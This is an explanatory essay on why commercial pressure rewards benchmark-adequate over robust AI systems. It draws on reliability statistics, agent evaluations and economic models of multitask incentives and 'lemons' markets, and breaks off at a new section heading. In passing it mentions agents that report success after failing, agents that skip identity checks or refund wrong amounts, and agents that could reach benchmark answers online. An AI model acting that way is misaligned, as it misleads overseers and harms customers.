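# Why deployment pressure favors benchmark-adequate over robust AI systems

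## What separates a good benchmark score from a robust system?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, X-ray images or simulated customer calls. Researchers run an AI system on all of them and usually publish a single score, the share it got right. Public leaderboards rank systems by these scores or by users' votes.

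A published benchmark score measures average-case performance, the share of cases a system gets right over a typical mix. Worst-case reliability is how often and how badly the system fails on the cases it handles worst. Suppose a customer-service program handles 97 refunds in 100 correctly. Its score is 97% whether the other three customers wait an extra day or their money goes to a stranger.

A robust system keeps performing well when inputs, wording, users or surroundings differ from those in the tests. For example, it treats "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" as the same request (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). Researchers use the term distribution shift when the cases a system handles in use differ from those in its training or testing, as when a hospital replaces its scanners or a bank takes on customers in a new country. Robustness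 is one part of a wider property, reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* draws on definitions from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness, the ability to recognize a likely failure, and limits on the harm a failure causes. Most evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) report only the mean success rate.

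Four parties have a stake in an AI system. The developer builds it. The buyer is the organization that acquires and deploys it, even if it is free. The user works with it, and the affected third party is subject to its results without having chosen or operated it. When a hospital adopts a program that reads scans, the hospital is the buyer, the radiologist is the user, and the patient is a third party who may never learn that a program was involved.

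The claim examined here is that people who choose AI systems see average scores and reward them, so developers supply too little robustness. Deployment pressure here means the commercial and organizational rewards for releasing or adopting a system soon, based on its headline scores. A benchmark-adequate system scores well enough on the accepted tests for someone to buy or release it, however it performs outside them. The claim could be wrong, because buyers may consider more than average scores, or robustness may improve as those scores rise. Robust systems may also be scarce because nobody yet knows how to build them, in which case better incentives would change little in the short run.

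### How the mix of cases decides the ranking

Suppose a hypothetical system A gets 98% of ordinary cases right and 40% of unusual ones, while system B gets 95% and 85%. On a benchmark where 5% of the cases are unusual, A scores 95.1% (0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40) and B scores 94.5%. In a workplace where 20% of the cases are unusual, A would get 86.4% right and B would get 93%.

| | System A | System B |
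|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases right | 98% | 95% |
| Unusual cases right | 40% | 85% |
| Benchmark (5% unusual) | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Workplace (20% unusual) | 86.4% | 93.0% |

System A ranks first on the leaderboard but makes nearly twice as many mistakes as system B in deployment, even though nobody cheated and every figure is correct. A scores 3 points higher than B on ordinary cases and 45 points lower on unusual ones, so B does better overall once unusual cases exceed 3/48 of the total, or 6.25%. They make up only 5% of the benchmark, so A scores slightly higher there.

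The weights also affect how much a developer gains from further work. On this benchmark, one extra point on ordinary cases raises the score as much as 19 extra points on unusual cases. In the workplace, one extra point on ordinary cases is equivalent to four on unusual cases.

Even if the mix of cases stays the same, the severity of failures can reverse the ranking. In 1,000 benchmark cases, A fails an average of 19 ordinary cases and 30 unusual ones, while B fails 47.5 and 7.5. If a failure in an unusual case does more than about 1.27 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, B does less harm overall. A buyer who rarely meets unusual cases, and loses little when they go wrong, is better off with A.

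Which system is more reliable therefore depends on the user, a point that Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes from older work on software. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one of them more often enters inputs that trigger a fault. Engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asked the first kind of question 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time would see about 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

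Zhao accepts benchmark results as evidence about reliability if the test cases match the intended use, or if someone can justify a correction for the difference. But many benchmarks consist of deliberately hard tasks, which help expose weaknesses but need not resemble users' everyday work. Acceptance tests, which buyers can write into contracts, draw their cases from the expected use instead.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

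An average over tasks also doesn't show whether a system would succeed again on the same task. Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Researchers have two measures for repeated attempts, with confusingly similar names.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to score a program-writing model, which solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. This measure makes sense for a programming tool when automatic tests can pick out a working version, but less sense for a system that issues refunds, where the first attempt moves the money. For such work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed pass^k, the chance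 that all k attempts succeed.

Two more invented systems show the difference. Both agents average 90% over 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10. The second solves every task with probability 0.9, independently on each attempt. With five attempts per task:

- The first agent's pass^5 is 90%, and so is its pass@5, since repetition changes nothing.
- The second agent's pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.

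One measure favors the first agent and the other favors the second, though their average scores are the same. Which agent a buyer should choose depends on the job. Staff can find out which ten tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person. The second agent may fail on any task, but if someone can easily check the result, a second try will usually fix it. Even a high pass^k does not fully capture worst-case reliability, because a customer whose request is among the first agent's ten bad tasks will never get it done, and neither measure accounts for how much damage a failure does.

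To estimate these quantities, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for that task is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, the formula gives 126/252, or one half. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The tester then averages over the tasks.

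Real agents fall between the two invented ones. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on all eight tries. The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the agent had always solved the same tasks. The agent evidently solved some tasks reliably and others only about half the time. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates tasks an agent solves consistently from those it solves inconsistently. The gap persists in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), where GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times.

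### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose a buyer wants assurance that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. A tester runs n cases and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the cases are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

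(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

When no failures occur in n trials, statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. Drug-safety specialists rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that no patient in a trial had, and that 3/n is the upper limit on that risk. The rule also applies to the AI program in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which turns written descriptions into formal engineering models and corrects its output until a checker accepts it. The program succeeded in all 604 cases, but this supports only the claim that its failure rate is below about 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

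By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is some 65 times the roughly 460 cases needed to estimate an average score near 95% to within two percentage points. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Even a system that truly fails once in 20,000 cases, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error.

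The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Thirty thousand variations on a few hundred customer requests provide much less information than 30,000 separate requests. Zhao adds that a change to the software or its surroundings can invalidate the earlier evidence.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate very low failure rates with fewer test runs. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million ordinarily takes about 10 million runs. The researchers gave three small language models school arithmetic problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that the failures clustered. For one model, about 82% of the errors on a problem about juggling balls occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Testing such inputs more often, and correcting for that in the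 calculation, cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. The method also distinguished between two models that both exceeded 99.9% accuracy on the same problem, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. It worked because the researchers could list every name and number that might vary. Nobody can list every request a help desk might receive, so it is unclear how much the method would reduce testing there.

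The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no worse than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate a comparable rate.

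Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but it does not settle the rate of deaths alone, because the category combines deaths with serious injuries and RAND's figure assumes no deaths at all. Waymo also gathered these miles largely by carrying passengers, so a buyer who wants direct proof about the rarest failures may not be able to get it before release.

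### How much robustness is worth paying for

Making a system more robust is not always worth the cost. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, warns that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. In its example, a service earns $1 million and answers 99.9% of requests. Raising the success rate to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

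Some faults are so rare that removing them is a waste of effort. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

The $900 figure assumes that every request has equal value, as Google acknowledges. The same chapter compares a contacts program that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The engineers would fix the first problem while the service runs, but would consider shutting the service down for the second. Human supervision also matters. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the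 rest may be a useful assistant, yet unacceptable when it works alone. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, unpredictable failures stop mattering once accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. By the rule of three, demonstrating those levels takes between 3,000 and 300,000 trials without a failure.

So the right amount of robustness varies from buyer to buyer, and a fragile system on the market doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. Something has gone wrong if buyers don't get the amount of robustness they would pay for if they could see it. In the workplace with 20% unusual cases, system B makes 66 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases than system A. If a mistake costs the buyer $50, B is worth $3,300 more per 1,000 cases. If B's robustness costs more than that to provide, the buyer is right to choose A. If it costs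 less, a buyer who knows only the scores of 95.1% for A and 94.5% for B will still choose A and lose money. Even a fully informed buyer counts only its own $50 loss, though a mistake may cost the patient or the customer much more.

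## Do higher benchmark scores bring higher reliability?

If a higher benchmark score also meant a more robust system, buyers could choose by score and developers could optimize for it with little harm. Around 2020, researchers tested this on image-recognition models and got two results that seem to conflict. Models with equal scores can behave very differently on unusual pictures, but when scores differ clearly, the model with the higher score usually does better on new pictures too.

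### Equal scores, different models

Researchers usually hold back part of their data during training and test the finished model on it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues pointed out that many different models may pass such a test equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce any of those models and the data give no reason to prefer one.

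One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak almost everybody can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about

β − γ

Here β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. If early case counts grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 fit the data, but so do β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. About 9% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 30% with the second. More early counts would not distinguish the two pairs, because early growth depends only on the difference between β and γ.

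The researchers found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used model, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the photographs. On the ordinary test the copies were effectively tied, with an average accuracy of about 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated photographs the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. A developer who kept the copy with the best ordinary test score would have had little idea how it ranked on pixelated photographs.

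### When rankings carry over

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report a more encouraging pattern in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new ImageNet test set, following the original collection and labeling procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each extra point on the old test came with slightly more than one extra point on the new one.

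That second finding counts against the suspicion that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the quirks of one test set. If they had, the later gains should have shrunk on new photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the models generalized poorly to them.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues studied larger changes, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and satellite images from later years. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on the changed data. After a standard rescaling, the points often lay close to a straight line, even for models with different designs and amounts of training. In those cases, a developer who worked only to raise the ordinary test score would usually have improved performance on the changed data too. This is evidence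 against the idea that pursuing higher average scores fails to improve robustness.

Miller and colleagues found that this relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions of small images, and for microscope slides of tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. It is also much less useful for comparing two nearly tied models. The relationship was found across models whose accuracy differs by many points, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by fractions of a point. A ten-point lead on a leaderboard is therefore much better evidence of robustness than a half-point lead, and a buyer comparing the top few entries often has only small leads to judge by.

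These experiments also measured only accuracy, with one answer per picture. An agent that issues refunds can fail in other ways, such as handling the same request correctly one day and wrongly the next, or reporting success when it has failed.

### How Princeton researchers measured agents' reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents for such failures. They evaluated 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from 2024 to 2026, and they post the results in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

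They used two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team kept the remaining 26. The errors had a large effect on scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the verified tasks, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

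Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Then the researchers changed the conditions:

- They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task.
- They made the agent's tools fail at random, for example by timing out.
- They altered data formats, so that a field named "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

After each task, the agent was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records of the runs and marked rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

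The team used these runs to calculate scores between 0 and 1 for the four parts of reliability. Consistency measures whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps, and cost similar amounts. Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are.

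The most direct measure of consistency is whether an agent succeeds every time or fails every time. If p is the share of runs in which it succeeds at a task, the score for that task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Of the two invented agents described earlier, which both average 90%, the one that always solves the same tasks scores 1, while the other has a true score of 0.64. With only five runs per task, the second agent's measured score would average about 0.71, because some tasks would come out the same way five times by luck.

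The first version of the formula had a mistake that gave a task a score of zero unless all its runs ended the same way. Four readers noticed, and the team corrected its results, so the earlier consistency figures cannot be compared with the current ones.

An agent can have high outcome consistency and still answer most questions wrong. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent answers 12.9% of the questions correctly and has an outcome consistency of 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 79.2% accuracy, also scores 0.84. The weak agent is consistent because it mostly fails the same questions each time. A buyer can learn which tasks not to give it, but still needs the accuracy figure to know how few tasks remain.

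The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, Princeton's *Agent* page gives 0.61, 0.80 and 0.95, which average 0.79. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic violations.

### How much reliability improved with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Readers can check this for particular models in the tracker. The table compares older and newer models. Its data for Google's models come from the page for Google, and its data for OpenAI's models come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

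| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy | Reliability | Reduction in errors | Reduction in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 61% | 38% |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 50% | 18% |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 53% | 50% |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 37% | 26% |
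| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 48% | 42% |

The 32-point rise in accuracy and the 0.10 rise in reliability aren't directly comparable because the scales differ. Even the weakest agent in the tracker has an overall reliability of 0.69, which leaves less room to rise. The last two columns allow a fairer comparison by showing the share of errors eliminated between the two models and the share of the gap to a perfect reliability score of 1 that was closed.

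By this measure, reliability clearly lagged on GAIA. On τ-bench it nearly kept pace in two of the three comparisons. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may differ because an airline agent has a limited set of tools and valid actions, whereas a web search can go wrong in many more ways. They also report that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though both are noticeably more accurate.

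Across all 15 agents, the more accurate ones tend to be more reliable. In the tracker's averages over both benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. On GAIA alone it is about 0.76. So if two agents differ widely in accuracy, a buyer who knows only their accuracy can usually guess which has the higher reliability score. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern for image models.

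Part of that correlation comes from the formula for predictability, which makes up a third of the total. The formula squares the difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages this over the tasks and subtracts the average from 1. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident therefore gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. It can raise that score by solving more tasks without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. Outcome consistency alone has a correlation of only about 0.43 with accuracy.

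### What improved and what did not

Newer agents generally break rules less often. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku, released in 2024, broke at least one rule in about 64% of tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The figure is about 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.2, did slightly better at about 5%. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

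Calibration has improved too. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scores 0.73 for calibration and GPT-5.5 scores 0.89. On GAIA, Gemini's Flash models rose from 0.63 to 0.79 between versions 2.5 and 3.5.

Good calibration alone is not enough for a user to know which tasks to check. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

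Results are mixed on how well a model's stated confidence helps identify its failures. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on this measure, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. But on GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77, while the far more accurate 3.5 Flash scored only 0.57. This may be because the newer model now solves the tasks that were visibly difficult and fails mainly where nothing looks wrong. In that case, a person who reviews only the low-confidence answers would catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

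Consistency has improved little overall. GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA. With five runs per task, that score implies that the model answered about 42% to 63% of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Its score of 0.83 on τ-bench implies mixed results on roughly 18% to 27% of tasks. Google's models improved more than the general trend. Their outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 to 0.84 for the Flash models and from 0.73 to 0.83 for Pro.

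Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. It may also contribute that the formula treats steady failure the same as steady success. Most agents choose similar kinds of actions each time but perform them in a different order. This matters much more to an auditor who has to reconstruct what an agent did than to a customer who only wants the right refund.

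Most agents are robust to failing tools and altered data formats, but some still do worse when the task is reworded. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its ordinary accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Rewording generally hurts performance less on τ-bench, where an agent that slightly misreads a request still chooses from a few permitted actions. On GAIA, rewording can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

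The researchers think calibration and safety may have improved most because developers deliberately trained for them. They cannot confirm this because the companies do not publish their training methods. The results also do not show whether other aspects of reliability improved less because of incentives or technical difficulty.

### How much weight the results can bear

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish reliability from accuracy because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept the objection that the two are the same for an agent that always succeeds, since it is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents still fail many tasks. By the rule of three, even an agent that solved all 26 τ-bench tasks could have a true failure rate of about 11% on tasks of that kind.

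The small number of tasks also makes close comparisons unreliable. Each τ-bench task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy, so the gap between GPT-5.5 (79.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.1%) is smaller than one task. The larger changes between generations are more convincing, especially where they appear on both benchmarks. Still, web questions and airline bookings are a narrow sample of the work companies give to agents.

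The researchers used one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the program that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps, and switching scaffolds can change the same model's GAIA accuracy by more than 20 points. A company that has built a scaffold around its own work, with checks before each payment, might see better reliability than the tracker shows. The researchers plan to test widely used scaffolds such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

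Some of the high robustness scores come from mild tests. The researchers injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but their published pseudocode then retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only 10.5% of the faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls return an error. An agent that does well under those conditions might do much worse during a long outage.

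The weights in the overall score are also open to dispute. Outcome consistency, probably the part customers would notice first, counts for only a ninth of the total. Resistance to tool faults and resistance to format changes together count for two ninths, but most agents are already near the maximum on both, which holds down the measured improvement. A buyer would do better to look at the individual scores that matter for the job. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend this, and describe their choice of measures as subjective.

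The measurements also have weaknesses. GPT-4o both wrote the reworded tasks and judged the rule violations, so its errors affect the scores. Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose their most likely output each time, so agents that run with more randomness in use may be less consistent than those tested. An audit of the GAIA setup found three ways agents could access the answers, including through copies of the benchmark on the web. The team closed these loopholes before producing the current figures.

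The tracker covers no model newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it cannot show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have closed the gap.

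## Why can it pay to improve the score and neglect robustness?

Some parts of reliability may have lagged behind accuracy for commercial reasons. Economists worked out much of the reasoning decades ago in models of schoolteachers, factory workers and used-car sellers. These models show when an honest and competent developer would earn more by raising a score than by making a system robust, and when the opposite holds.

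### When the market pays well for only one of two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the "principal") who pays a worker (the "agent") for a job with several parts. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they can drill the basic skills in the exam. A model with only one task cannot capture the opponents' worry, because better pay just brings more work. When there are several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

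The same reasoning applies to a developer that divides its effort between the benchmark score (a1) and robustness (a2). Suppose the two efforts together cost

½(a1² + a2²) + 0.5·a1·a2

The squared terms make each additional unit of effort cost more than the one before. The last term makes each effort more expensive as the other increases, since both need the same engineers, computers and weeks before release. The developer earns v1·a1 + v2·a2, where v1 and v2 are what the market pays for a unit of each effort. If buyers can see scores but not robustness, v2 will be low.

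The developer earns most when one more unit of either effort would cost exactly what it brings in. These are the first-order conditions:

v1 = a1 + 0.5·a2

v2 = a2 + 0.5·a1

Solving them gives

a1 = (v1 − 0.5·v2) / 0.75

a2 = (v2 − 0.5·v1) / 0.75

The table keeps the reward for robustness at 0.6 and varies the reward for the score. The last two columns are for the case where the efforts help each other, which makes the final term in the cost −0.5·a1·a2.

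| Reward for score (v1) | Score effort, competing | Robustness effort, competing | Score effort, helping | Robustness effort, helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

When work on the score and work on robustness compete, raising the score's reward from 1 to 1.2 ends all work on robustness, even though the reward for robustness is unchanged. When they help each other, the same change increases work on robustness. Better training data, for example, might improve both. Whether deployment pressure harms robustness therefore depends on which case is more realistic. Miller and colleagues found that more accurate image models usually perform better on changed pictures, which suggests that the two kinds of work often help each other. It is less clear what happens in the last weeks before a release, when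 a team may have to choose between another point on a leaderboard and another round of testing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out what the employer should do about an unmeasurable task. If the other task can be measured perfectly, the best reward for it is

v1 = B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

B1 and B2 are what one more unit of each effort is worth to the employer. The ratio C12/C22 shows how strongly the efforts compete, and is 0.5 in the example. If both efforts are worth 1, the employer should pay only 0.5 for the score. This result assumes workers do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, as many teachers do.

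This may explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and costly. A builder with such a bonus might rush the details that the homeowner can't easily check. Commercial clients can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI developer could likewise set up a separate robustness team, though this would help little if the team's budget depended on sales, which in turn depended on the score.

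An employer can decide to pay less for the measured task. In the AI market, the reward for a higher score, v1, depends on the choices of many buyers, so nobody sets it. Buyers might all be better off if developers competed less over scores, but a single buyer who ignores scores has almost no effect.

### Benchmarks as a way of paying developers

A benchmark's designer does have some control, through the weight given to each test item. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted the multitask model to this choice. In their version a designer publishes the weights, and a developer then decides how much to spend on different kinds of training. The best weights are

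v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

Here w lists how much society values improvement on each item. M records how far the items improve when the developer responds to the weights, including cases where one kind of training affects several items. Σ measures the noise in the results, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. The designer should start with each item's value, then reduce the weight of items that are noisy or hard to improve. For a single item with improvability x and noise s, the weight is v = w·x/(x + r·s). If r·s = 1, an item with x = 4 should get a weight equal to 80% of its value, and one with x = 1 should get half.

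The full formula also accounts for competition between items. Suppose that, with the competing efforts from before, society values score and robustness equally, at 1 each, and the test measures the score almost perfectly but robustness with noise of r·s = 1. The best weights are then 0.75 for the score and 0.5 for robustness, which lead to efforts of about 0.67 and 0.17. If the designer cut only the weight on robustness and left the score's at 1, the developer would do no robustness work. A good designer therefore also reduces the reward for the score when robustness is hard to measure.

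Haupt and colleagues examined the consequences of weighting every item equally in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. They estimated what society values from a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. They then used a language model to identify the work activities each question drew on. Only about 6% of the questions' weight fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an aid, while 27% to 29% fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions was worse on both counts than at least one general-knowledge question.

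They estimated the cost of improving on each question using models with 4 billion parameters, trained in varying amounts. Fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, was the cheapest method for half of the questions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, was cheapest for about a third. More pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, was cheapest for 14%, and those questions cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as the ones suited to fine-tuning. A developer who gets equal credit for every question would start with the cheap ones. To measure noise, the researchers compared eight copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random seeds. Even after allowing for difficulty, questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings with deliberately tempting wrong answers, were about three times as noisy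 as those from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

These results support the idea that equal weights direct effort toward whatever is easy to improve. They don't show that robustness is neglected, because the researchers did not measure it. Their measure of welfare counts only workers' wishes and leaves out consumers, students, scientists and the safety of third parties. Someone who cares most about scientific discovery could reasonably rank the mathematics questions much higher. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and Haupt and colleagues say they cannot tell which way that biases the results.

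### When buyers cannot recognize a robust system

So far the low reward for robustness has been an assumption. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how quality can be poorly rewarded even when buyers care about it. His main example was the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers do not.

Suppose half the AI systems on a market are robust. A robust one is worth $3,000 a year to a buyer and costs $2,200 to supply. A fragile one is worth $1,000 and costs $600. Both have the same benchmark score, so a buyer can't tell them apart and will pay at most the average value, $2,000. At that price the developers of robust systems lose money, so they leave the market or stop spending on robustness. Once buyers realize that only fragile systems remain, the price falls to $1,000 or less. Nobody sells robust systems, even though each would have produced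 $800 more in value than it cost, compared with $400 for a fragile one.

If at least 60% of the systems were robust, their average value would be at least $2,200, and the developers of robust systems could stay in the market. But any one of those developers could save $1,600 by dropping robustness, and its price would hardly change. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge quality by a market-wide statistic, the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group.

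A market can even disappear. In Akerlof's mathematical example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which buyers value at 0.75p. No price attracts buyers, even though every car is worth more to them than to its owner.

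*Security Economics* (Moore, 2024), a guide published by the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge project, describes the same problem in the market for secure software. Buyers can't check a claim that a program is secure, so they won't pay extra for it. They judge by features they can see, such as price and the user interface, so developers put their effort there. In the AI market, a benchmark score would be one of those visible features.

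A used car's owner has learned its faults by driving it, but an AI developer may not know how its system will behave on unusual cases, especially if models with equal scores can differ as much as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did. When buyer and seller are equally uncertain, Akerlof's model no longer predicts that bad products drive out good ones, because the two can trade at the product's expected value. The developer would still have little reason to learn more about how its system behaves, unless it could prove its findings to buyers.

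### When somebody else suffers the failure

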